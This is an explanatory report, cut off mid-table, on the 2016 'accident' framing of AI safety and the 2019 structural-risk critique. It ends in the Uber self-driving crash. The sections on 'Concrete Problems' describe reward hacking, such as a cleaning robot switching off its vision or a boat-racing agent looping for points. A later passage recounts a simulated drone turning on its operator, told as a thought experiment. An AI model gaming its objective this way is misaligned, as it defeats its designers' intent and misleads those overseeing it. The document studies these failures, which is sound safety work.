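# The accident framing of AI safety in 2016 and the structural-risk critique

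## What did the 2016 paper count as an accident, and what did it leave out?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend without causing harm. Writers on the subject often sort the possible harms by cause. An accident is unintended and harmful behaviour of a machine learning system that comes from poor design. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. In a February 2019 essay, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that these two categories hide a further source of danger, which they called structural risk: the competition and incentives around the people who build and use AI. Their argument raises the question of whether researchers who thought in terms of accidents looked for faults in machines and overlooked the commercial and political pressures that put faulty machines into use,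 or simply chose to work on one problem among several.

This sense of "accident" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper that six machine learning researchers released that June. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, a Google research group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about half a year old. The paper is part literature review and part research agenda. It describes five technical problems, reviews existing work on each, and proposes experiments that readers could start right away.

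### Learning systems, objectives and rewards

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe machine learning as the development of digital systems that get better at a task through experience. To make a speech recogniser, for example, engineers collect recordings with correct transcripts instead of writing out rules. They run the recordings through a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the settings that improve the program's own transcripts.

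A system "improves" when training raises its objective function, a formal measure of success that a computer can calculate. Amodei gave examples in an August 2016 conversation with Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, which Conn (2016), *Transcript*, published for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. For a speech system the measure might be the fraction of words it gets right, for an image classifier the fraction of pictures it classifies correctly, and for a program that plays the board game Go the probability of winning. Anything the designer cares about but has not expressed in the objective function has no effect on what the system learns.

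Much of the 2016 paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns without correct answers to copy. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a room, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will miss better options, so it also has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Amodei and colleagues expected safety problems to grow as reinforcement learning spread, as agents and their environments became more complex, and as systems gained autonomy. A person can ignore the output of a speech recogniser, but a system that runs an industrial process can do damage before anyone has time to step in.

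### Three wordings of one definition

Amodei and colleagues define an accident more than once, in slightly different words. In the abstract and conclusion, it is "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design a real-world AI system badly. In the introduction, they list the possible errors: designers specify the wrong objective function, are not careful about the learning process, or make some other machine-learning implementation error. In the second section, they describe a situation in which a human designer had some objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system deployed for that task "produced harmful and unexpected results".

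In all three wordings, the harm comes from the work of making the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then sorts safety problems "according to where in the process things went wrong", meaning a technical process in which someone writes down a goal, checks behaviour against it, and trains the system. The designer means well but may choose a bad measure, lack data, or lack the time to supervise. The second section's description mentions deployment, but only as something that has already happened when the trouble starts, and the paper does not look for the fault in the decision to deploy.

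### Five problems and one cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates each kind of design failure with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office using ordinary cleaning tools.

The first kind of accident happens when the designer writes down the wrong objective. If the objective leaves out something that matters, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls the result a negative side effect. For example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and knocking over a vase in its path is quicker than going around it. The reward does not mention vases. The designer can add a penalty for breaking them, but the office also has electrical sockets, walls and many other things that nobody will think to list. The designer wants something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense", but nobody knows how to write common sense as a formula.

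"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers several ways to penalise side effects, and their flaws show how hard a side effect is to define. One is to penalise change itself, by measuring the distance between the present state of the office and its state when the robot started. The robot would then resist every other source of change too, including the people who work there. Another is to compare the office with how it would have looked had the robot stood still. This is better, but standing still can cause harm if the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. A third is to penalise the agent for having influence at all, using a measure called empowerment, roughly the amount of information that its possible actions could transmit to its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so it counts as one bit, about the least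 influence the measure can register.

The other way to get the objective wrong is to write one that the system can satisfy without doing the job. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this reward hacking. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can switch off its vision. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it can make messes. If the designer has noticed that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. This last case is an instance of Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

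Reward hacking had already happened in real systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. A year later, Amodei described another case in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. OpenAI had trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent could keep scoring points by circling in one small lagoon, so it did that and never finished the race.

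Amodei and colleagues anticipate an obvious reply to all this, that each bad objective is one designer's lapse and no topic for research. They answer that the same general causes keep producing bad objectives, and they list six:

- goals that the system can only partly observe
- the sheer complexity of powerful agents
- rewards that depend on abstract concepts
- Goodhart's law
- feedback loops
- the fact that some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent could tamper with the device

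So *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* goes beyond the individual designer to include conditions that many designers share. But all six conditions concern machines and measurements. The list leaves out other shared conditions, such as prices, deadlines and rivals.

The feedback-loop example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes closest to a commercial setting. An advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular, so a brief burst of clicks can make an advert permanently dominant. The paper treats this case as a minor concern, on the grounds that the company will find the fault in testing or replace the system when results are poor, and will lose only some revenue in the meantime. That is plausible where the fault costs the company money. The paper does not discuss loops that harm users and raise revenue.

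An accident can also happen when the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put aside a stray phone. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the building about every object, but as Amodei told Baum in the Conn transcript, nobody would buy such a robot. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this the problem of scalable oversight. The true measure might be how happy the user would be after spending hours inspecting the result, so training has to rely on something easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The paper proposes a test in which an agent sees its reward in only a fraction of its attempts, 10% in the simplest experiment, while the researchers score it on all of them. The agent then has to learn which easily checked signals predict the real reward, and when they stop predicting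 it.

Money does enter the paper here, as a limit on how much supervision a system gets. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes that limit as given and looks for ways to make the supervision go further. Amodei's explanation that constant questions would destroy the robot's economic value suggests that the limit is set by someone selling a product. Semi-supervised learning can't determine how much supervision that seller would allow if a competing robot asked fewer questions.

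Finally, accidents can happen during learning even when the objective is right and easy enough to check. An agent has to try things in order to learn, but there are some things it should never try, and this problem is called safe exploration. A cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers who train robot helicopters write in a rule, such as one that makes the machine gain height whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when they can name every disaster in advance, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doubts that anyone could do so for a system that runs a power grid. The alternatives it suggests include letting the agent explore in simulation, or only where a mistake is recoverable. For example, a drone may dive as long as a trusted controller could still pull it out.

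Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the conditions it meets in use. A robot that learned to clean on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. When such systems perform poorly in new conditions, they often remain confident, so nobody gets a warning.

One standard correction shows why the problem is hard to fix. If engineers know the distribution of inputs in training, p₀(x), and in use, p\*(x), they can weight each training example by the ratio p\*(x)/p₀(x). If night-time pictures make up 1% of the training data and 20% of the inputs in use, each one counts twenty times. When the two distributions are far apart, a few examples carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and correct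 answers stays the same in both settings. Nobody can test that without correct answers from the new setting, and those are usually missing. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a safety problem in its own right, since a false assumption here leads to silent failure.

Amodei's favourite real example of distributional shift was a Google photo-captioning system that labelled a picture of a Black person as a gorilla. He told Wiblin that the people in the training photographs were mostly white, that the algorithm also had problems, and that the system gave no sign that the picture was unfamiliar. He also mentioned that people at Google had thought a little about the danger beforehand. The 2016 scheme can trace the failure to the data and the missing warning, but it has no category for what a company does about a worry it already has when it releases a product.

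### What falls outside

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" opens by listing concerns about the privacy, security, fairness, economic and military implications of AI. It strongly supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then turns to "another class of problem", which is accidents. A section on related efforts near the end gives each neighbouring topic a line. Under "Abuse" it asks, "How do we prevent the misuse of ML systems to attack or harm people?" and cites only an open letter on autonomous weapons. A footnote separates abuse from security. A criminal who fools someone else's face-recognition system is a security problem because he attacks a legitimate system, while a criminal who trains a program to break into websites is committing abuse with a system of his own. Under "Policy" the paper asks, "How do we predict and respond to the economic and social consequences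 of ML?"

The policy question concerns how machine learning affects the economy and society, and its references include studies of automation and jobs. The critics of 2019 were interested in the reverse: how economic and political competition affects the way people build and release machine learning systems. The 2016 paper does not discuss that influence or mention competition between developers.

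The paper's account of accidents fits poorly when a company knowingly ships a flawed system, a case the paper does not include. Suppose the company behind the cleaning robot finds in testing that the robot sometimes washes pets with soap. The engineers know why, and they know that another three months of training on office data would mostly fix it, but a rival is about to launch, so the company ships now. This is still distributional shift, and the abstract's wording still roughly applies, since nobody intended the harm. But the results are no longer "unexpected", as the second section requires, and the designer has not specified a wrong objective, run short of affordable supervision or misjudged the training data. The designer understood the problem, and the company accepted the risk in order to ship sooner.

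A generous reader might stretch the introduction's phrase about not being careful with the learning process to cover this company. The paper's remedies still would not solve the problem, because each gives a designer a better method, and this designer already has an adequate one and has decided not to wait for it.

### A wider list that had the same hole

Amodei and colleagues chose to focus narrowly on accidents, since a broader agenda already existed. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) had drafted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with input from a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter. Amodei and colleagues cite this agenda and note that it discusses accidents more briefly and covers several other topics.

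The earlier list is in almost the reverse order of theirs. Russell and colleagues begin with economics: which jobs machines will take over and when, how that will affect wages and inequality, and whether policies such as a basic income would help. Law and ethics follow, with liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. Computer science comes next, under four headings: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security, and control. Most of what the 2016 paper calls accidents would fall under validity. Russell and colleagues illustrate validity with a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt out and cleans it up again, a problem later called reward hacking.

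Yet the longer list has no item on races between developers either. The closest it comes is in its questions about weapons, which include whether autonomous weapons might make governments less averse to conflict or lead to "accidental" wars. Its introduction does describe a "virtuous cycle" in which, once a technology moves from the laboratory to the market, small gains in performance are worth large sums, and the money pays for more research. By narrowing the agenda to accidents, the 2016 paper dropped unemployment, law and weapons, but not competition between AI developers, which the broader agenda had not included.

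### Why the authors kept it narrow

The reasons Amodei and colleagues gave were about avoiding speculation. Public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, above all a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal. They thought invoking such scenarios was unnecessary and tended to make discussion imprecise. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems of the time. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post with which Google announced the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for concerns to rest on real machine learning research.

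Amodei later told Wiblin that the existing AI safety community wrote about utility functions in abstract terms, and that he could not see what to do with that work. He said mainstream machine learning researchers largely believed that AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, so they wanted nothing to do with it. He hoped to show them that they could use ordinary methods to work on unsafe systems, by studying small, present-day versions of problems that would also arise in far more powerful machines.

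By Amodei's account in the Conn transcript, the approach worked. He recalled that Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, had told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. By July 2017 Amodei, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, had trained agents without any hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and a second model learned from those choices what to reward. This was a working system for scalable oversight about a year after the 2016 paper described the problem, and it is the best argument for having kept the agenda narrow.

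These reasons do not explain why the paper left out competition. Unlike superintelligence, rivalry between technology companies was not a remote or speculative topic in 2016. But nobody could study it by training a small agent in a toy environment, so requiring topics to be ready for machine learning experiments would have excluded it without anyone having to argue against it.

### Blind spot or division of labour

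"Research is a process of specialization, and not everyone can work on everything," Amodei told Baum in the Conn transcript. He was content for a good part of the field to leave social impacts to others as long as enough people took them up, and he said that he was interested in fairness and the economic effects of machine learning himself. On this view, a paper can focus on accidents without implying that other dangers matter less.

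The institutions around the paper support him to some extent. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, welcomed the paper on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, as a set of five technical problems about "accident risk". He disclosed that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. Open Philanthropy also considered other risks. Daniel Dewey, who wrote the 2015 priorities with two co-authors, had become its program officer for advanced AI. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, separated misalignment risks, about whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, about how influential actors will react to the rise of advanced AI. An undated Open Philanthropy programme page lists "misuse, accidents, or harmful societal effects" and offers money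 for strategic and policy work as well as technical research.

Amodei's answer in a July 2017 interview counts against this. Wiblin asked him what dangers he saw in very advanced AI. Amodei described systems with badly specified goals or unreliable behaviour, and then systems that work as intended in the hands of a disturbed individual, a hostile organisation or a state whose views are at odds with humanity's. "That's in my mind, the range of risks," he concluded. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would later object to this division into accidents and misuse. An interview answer is not a considered taxonomy, so it is limited evidence. But Wiblin had asked about dangers in general, not the scope of a paper, and Amodei still named only these two kinds.

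Earlier in the same conversation, Amodei had said that the OpenAI safety team also did "a little bit of strategy stuff", meaning how to get AI organisations to cooperate with one another and with policymakers. Wiblin, summing up the interview, wrote that OpenAI was cooperating closely with DeepMind to avoid a race to deploy technologies before anyone had shown them to be safe. So the worry about racing was part of Amodei's work, even though he did not list it among the risks.

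In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage and colleagues, surveyed the deliberate use of AI to harm the security of people, organisations and states. It grew out of a workshop they had held in Oxford a year earlier. Its 26 authors, listed in order of contribution, include Allan Dafoe (seventh), Steinhardt (fourteenth) and Amodei (last). The report divides the field much as the 2016 paper had. It covers intended harm and leaves unintended harm to the AI safety literature, for which it cites the 2016 paper among others. It also excludes a category that falls between the two, "system-level threats" that arise when actors without malicious aims interact. Its examples are conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act ever faster, and a "race to the bottom" on AI safety between groups that seek an advantage over one another. The report calls such threats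 "real, important, and urgent" but beyond its scope.

This evidence counts against the charge of a blind spot. Amodei and Steinhardt, two of the 2016 paper's six authors, signed a 2018 statement that races on safety were urgent. So did Dafoe, who a year later co-wrote the complaint that people overlooked them. Dafoe evidently did not think in 2018 that leaving a subject out of a report meant failing to see it. However, Amodei's place at the end of the author list suggests that he had little to do with the wording, and we cannot tell from a 2018 text what he or Steinhardt had in mind in June 2016. The opposite view, that the omission reflected a division of labour, also has a problem. Somebody has to do each part, and both the 2016 paper and the 2018 misuse report left competition out of scope.

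OpenAI, where Amodei was then working, went further that spring. In its Charter, which The Next Web (2018) covered on 10 April, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This passage appears under the heading "Long-term safety", so by 2018 at least one leading laboratory treated competition as a safety matter and not only a policy question. The promise covered the last stretch before AGI, and the Charter contains no corresponding pledge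 for the products that companies would release in the meantime. Under its next heading, OpenAI commits itself to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

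## What did the 2019 essay say was missing?

Ten months after OpenAI published its Charter, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) expanded the worry about racing into a general argument about where harm from AI comes from. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote the short essay with governments in mind and published it on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Nearly 20 governments had adopted national AI plans, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that these plans would address too few kinds of problems and solutions.

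Zwetsloot and Dafoe were criticizing the safety field from within. They thanked Miles Brundage, first author of the 2018 misuse report, for his input, and OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, for institutional support. Much of their argument was already in print. Six months earlier, Dafoe had described four sources of catastrophic risk in *AI Governance* (2018): lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values, and competition that forces everyone to give up other things they value to keep up. He called all four negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible.

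### The last link in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI risk was usually divided into accidents and misuse. They used both terms a little more broadly than the 2016 paper and the 2018 report did. They counted any harm from an AI system behaving in unintended ways as an accident, whether or not poor design was to blame. Misuse included any unethical use, of which malicious use was the clearest case.

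They object that the accident and misuse categories both direct attention to the last step before the harm. When a self-driving car hits someone, an investigator who thinks in terms of accidents asks what the car failed to recognise, and one who thinks in terms of misuse asks who abused the technology. Neither has much reason to ask why the company was testing on public roads so early. The remedies also target the last step: ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. If the causes go back further, governments are missing earlier chances to prevent the harm.

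Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, builds on the essay and opens with an example of how strongly the last step attracts attention. In May 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a simulated drone that attacked its own operator because the operator kept stopping it from hitting its targets. The press ran stories about rogue military AI until the Air Force explained the next day that the colonel had described a thought experiment. Kilian wants analysts to look beyond such a machine to the forces that would lead a military to deploy it, such as distrust between rival states.

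The misuse and accident categories also each focus on the behaviour of one agent. Someone worried about misuse tries to change the motives, incentives or access of a malicious individual. Someone worried about accidents tries to improve the "patience, competence or caution of an engineer". Both assume that the danger would fall significantly if that one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.

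Social scientists describe this as a contrast between agency and structure. An explanation from agency refers to what a person did, and an explanation from structure refers to the position that person was in. Sterken (2018), discussing the philosopher Sally Haslanger, gives the example of a student's essay grade. Normally the quality of the essay explains the grade. But if the teacher marks on a curve, a better explanation has to mention the rest of the class, because a student can write a better essay and get the same grade if everyone else has improved too.

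Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) explain the practical reason in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Many hikers might set off an avalanche on a steep slope, so preventing one by controlling hikers means stopping all of them. *Social Explanation and Social Structure* (2012), a handout from a lecture by Haslanger, draws the same contrast between triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause starts a process, while a structuring cause explains why the trigger leads to one result and not another. A skier's weight triggers the avalanche, and the slope explains why that weight did more than leave a track.

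The comparison has a limit, because skiers do not make the slope steep. In a race between companies, each company adds to the pressure on all the others, so the people who might set off a disaster also help create the conditions for it.

### The counterfactual test in numbers

The essay's central question is whether the risk would fall much if a single actor behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not quantify this. The following example is invented for this report.

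If ten developers each build a powerful system, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.9^10, or about 34.9%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 65.1%.

| What changes | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 65.1% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 1 − 0.9⁹ | 61.3% |
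| Five developers become perfectly safe | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41.0% |
| All ten halve their chance to 5% | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40.1% |

If one developer removes every danger from its work, the total risk falls by less than four percentage points. If every developer makes a much smaller improvement, the total falls by 25 points, slightly more than if half the industry removed every danger.

These results depend on several assumptions, including that the developers are equally dangerous. Suppose instead that one has a 50% chance of causing a disaster and the other nine have a 1% chance each. The total chance of a disaster is then 54.3%, and it falls to 8.6% if the reckless developer becomes completely safe. In that case, the right policy is to find the reckless developer and stop it.

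The example also assumes that the other developers don't react. If the safe developer slows down and each of the other nine takes slightly more risk to exploit the gap, raising its chance from 10% to 11%, the total returns to 65.0% and the gain disappears. If the others copy the safe developer instead, the gain is larger than the table shows.

A third assumption is that the developers' failures are independent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, criticises older accident models for treating failures as random when risk depends on how the whole system is built. If all ten developers relied on the same faulty component, and it had a 10% chance of failing everywhere at once, the total risk would be only 10%, and making one developer safe would not reduce it.

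The example also assumes that only the first disaster matters. That may fit a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, but it does not fit car crashes, where a second crash adds to the harm of the first. If harms add up, the relevant measure is the expected number of disasters, which starts at 1.0. One safe developer lowers it to 0.9, and ten half-safe developers lower it to 0.5. Each developer's caution then reduces that number by exactly its own share, so acting alone is not futile. The test is therefore strongest for one-off catastrophes and weaker for the everyday failures that make up most of the record so far.

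This example involves no competition. One developer makes little difference simply because there are ten. A risk can therefore pass the counterfactual test without incentives having caused any of it. Showing that incentives matter requires explaining why each developer's chance is 10%. If hurry had raised it from 1%, removing the hurry would cut the total from 65.1% to 9.6%, which corresponds to making the slope less steep. The essay conflates the two ideas, but they need different evidence. The counterfactual test needs a count of the dangerous actors, and the claim about incentives needs a history of how those actors made their decisions.

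Whether a harm counts as structural also depends on when the question is asked. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by changing the alignment or safety controls of one system. If the fourth developer in the ten-developer world causes a disaster, better conduct by that developer would have prevented it, so the harm is not structural under this definition. But a year earlier, nobody could have lowered the risk much by correcting the fourth developer, because nobody knew it would be the fourth. After a disaster, there is always a final cause to blame, which may help explain why investigators so readily classify disasters as accidents.

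The result also depends on who counts as one agent. The company that ships its pet-washing robot early because a rival is about to launch would probably still do so if it replaced one of its engineers, so at that level the risk looks structural. It might wait if it replaced its chief executive, which makes the risk look like a choice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) places the problem inside the organisation. It argues that a company can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because the same organisational dynamics are at work within those processes.

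### How AI changes the situation people are in

Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide the subject into two directions of influence. In one, AI changes political, social and economic conditions so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to make risky choices. Their most developed example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by being able to strike back after being hit, which is called second-strike capability. This depends on missiles, submarines and command systems that the enemy cannot find and destroy. AI might improve data collection and analysis enough for some states to track these forces and perhaps destroy them. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it never wanted a war. This could happen without any AI system failing or being used in the fighting.

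Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the plausibility of this example "remains to be seen". It also fits the counterfactual test less neatly than they suggest. If one of two nuclear rivals declines to build a tracking system, it relieves the other's fear but leaves its own forces exposed, so it is unlikely to decline. Each rival has the power to reduce the danger and a strong motive not to, which is different from being too small to matter.

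Cyber operations have a similar problem, which scholars call the cybersecurity dilemma. States break into one another's networks before any conflict starts, and the side that finds an intruder can't easily tell whether it is there to watch for an attack or to prepare one. Many analysts worry that AI will strengthen attackers more than defenders. If they are right, states will feel more pressure to get into rival networks early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

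Outside security, the essay's examples are economic. AI may increase returns to scale, meaning big companies gain more from each step in size than small ones do, and so lead to monopoly. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest this could happen because AI makes it easier to coordinate work inside a large company. AI may also make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and cheaper to collect and sell personal data. In each case, the AI works as the company intends, and the harm falls on other people.

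### How the situation changes AI

Existing institutions and rivalries also affect how people build and use AI, so they can cause harms that look at first like plain accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's domestic example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which they trace partly to career and market pressure on the engineers. The general problem is a trade-off between safety and performance. If a safety feature makes a product slower, clumsier or later, anyone who has to impress a boss or beat a rival has a reason to weaken it. Better engineering helps, they write, but somebody also has to change the pressures. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and legal liability, but the usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise.

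Competing countries have no authority above them. The essay cites Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense until 2017, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He said the United States would build them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

Work took the same position in an article on the defence news site Breaking Defense (2017), promising that "we are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit." Before launch, people would give the weapon five approved targets in order of priority, and if it could not find the fifth, it would have to dive into the sea or destroy itself. The article noted that such restraint is a handicap against an enemy that does not share it. The NZ Herald reported that, while in office, Work allowed an exception for things that happen faster than a human can react.

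In March 2018, after leaving government, Work spoke at a press briefing. The Center for a New American Security (2018), a Washington think tank, published a transcript. He said that the United States was trying to keep humans in the loop and that some competitors might not want to. When a reporter asked whether the United States was ahead of China in AI, Work replied that he would never approach a competition by saying so, and that it was better to act as though the two were level. If officials on both sides follow that rule, each will feel the pressure of a close race even if the race is not close.

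This evidence shows that one informed official reasoned as the essay predicts, but not that the pressure would have left him no choice. An official who says that only the enemy could force him to do something is also preparing a justification in case he later wants to do it, and outsiders have trouble telling a real constraint from an excuse.

### Two recommendations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe first call for a wider range of experts. People worried about misuse were consulting experts on other technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as biotechnology, and people worried about accidents were consulting machine learning researchers. The essay proposes adding social scientists and historians, many of whom study how bad outcomes such as war, segregation and climate change come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. It partly blames social scientists for their own absence because,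 apart from some economists, they had been slow to take an interest in AI.

They also ask governments and researchers to spend more time on shared norms and institutions. A company can fix accidental bias in its own algorithm without anyone else's help. When the situation itself rewards risk, the essay argues, people have to change their behaviour together, as the ten developers do when they all halve their chances. The essay lists what this requires:

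- a common definition of the problem
- agreement on where to draw the lines
- technical means of monitoring those lines
- political means of punishing anyone who crosses them

Monitoring is a technical problem, so this plan needs engineers as much as diplomats. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't promise success, but they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as cases in which states held off a technology's dangers "at least for a while". Dafoe was more confident in 2018, when he wrote that building the right institutions was plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks, though neither text describes such an institution.

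### How much does the argument establish?

The essay's main historical illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. On one reading, Europe's railways helped to cause it, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Armies moved by train on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and each feared being late. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that railway timetables had "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. The National Archives in London describes general staffs who all ruled out improvisation and so became prisoners of their own timetables.

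Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out several positions. Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed the diplomats, partly because the continental governments gave so little thought to what a settlement might look like. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to grow too strong later. He thinks France and Russia mobilised only because they already expected war, and that the exact order of mobilisations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker also holds Germany chiefly responsible.

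If Copeland and Schuker are right, a different decision in Berlin might have prevented the war, so 1914 fails the counterfactual test. It passes if Taylor was right. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, expects historians never to settle it for long. He recalls that when he taught the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do worse because neither can safely trust the other, a student would occasionally ask, "Who put the people in this situation?" Jervis thinks this is a good question, since others helped to bring Europe to the edge in 1914, and Germany's own earlier conduct may have produced the encirclement it feared. The structure that governments face is therefore partly the result of what particular governments did earlier.

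The essay's basic claim holds without the railway example. Clarke and Whittlestone use fossil fuels, which change the climate even when every engine and power station works properly and nobody intends harm. This example shows that a technology can do great damage without malfunction or malice, so a list containing only accidents and misuse is incomplete.

The essay doesn't estimate how much of the risk from AI is structural, and it presents its claim that one agent's behaviour often makes little difference as an "assumption". Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) is structural, but this is a judgement, not a measurement. Clarke and Whittlestone doubt that it makes sense to ask what share of the risk is structural, since one can examine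 the incentives behind any risk. Kilian argues that structural dynamics are the more pressing challenge but admits that research on them remains limited.

The essay calls research on accidents useful and asks for a structural perspective to "complement" it. Dafoe's 2018 agenda explicitly assigns the technical question of how to build AI to safety research, citing the 2016 paper among others, and leaves the institutions and contexts around AI to a separate field, governance. Dafoe also called scholarly attention to the AI revolution negligible, so few people were working on governance at that point.

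The essay is a little unfair to accident research when it describes the goal as making an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Amodei and colleagues were looking for general methods that any engineer could use. Once such a method is published, all ten developers in the example can adopt it. If they all do, and each halves its chance of an accident, the risk of at least one accident drops to 40.1%. Technical work can therefore achieve what the essay says often requires coordinated change.

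Whether it does so depends on the trade-offs of using the method. A method that also improves the product will probably spread by itself. If a method delays a release by three months, perhaps only three of the ten will use it, and the total risk falls only to 59.0%.

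## What caused the Uber crash that the critics cite?

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own self-driving system, and the only person in it was a paid operator in the driver's seat. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier. The crash is the only real failure of an AI system that Zwetsloot and Dafoe examine, so their claim that incentives can cause what look like accidents depends heavily on it.

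### The essay's version

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, commentators first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of self-driving cars, but later investigations found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make their car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit because of its poor market prospects.

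When the essay appeared in February 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, had published only a preliminary report, which did not establish a probable cause (Fortune, 2018). The NTSB adopted its final report in November 2019.

### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records. Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its past positions and from how objects of that class usually move. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of the object's past positions.

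The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar picked up Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
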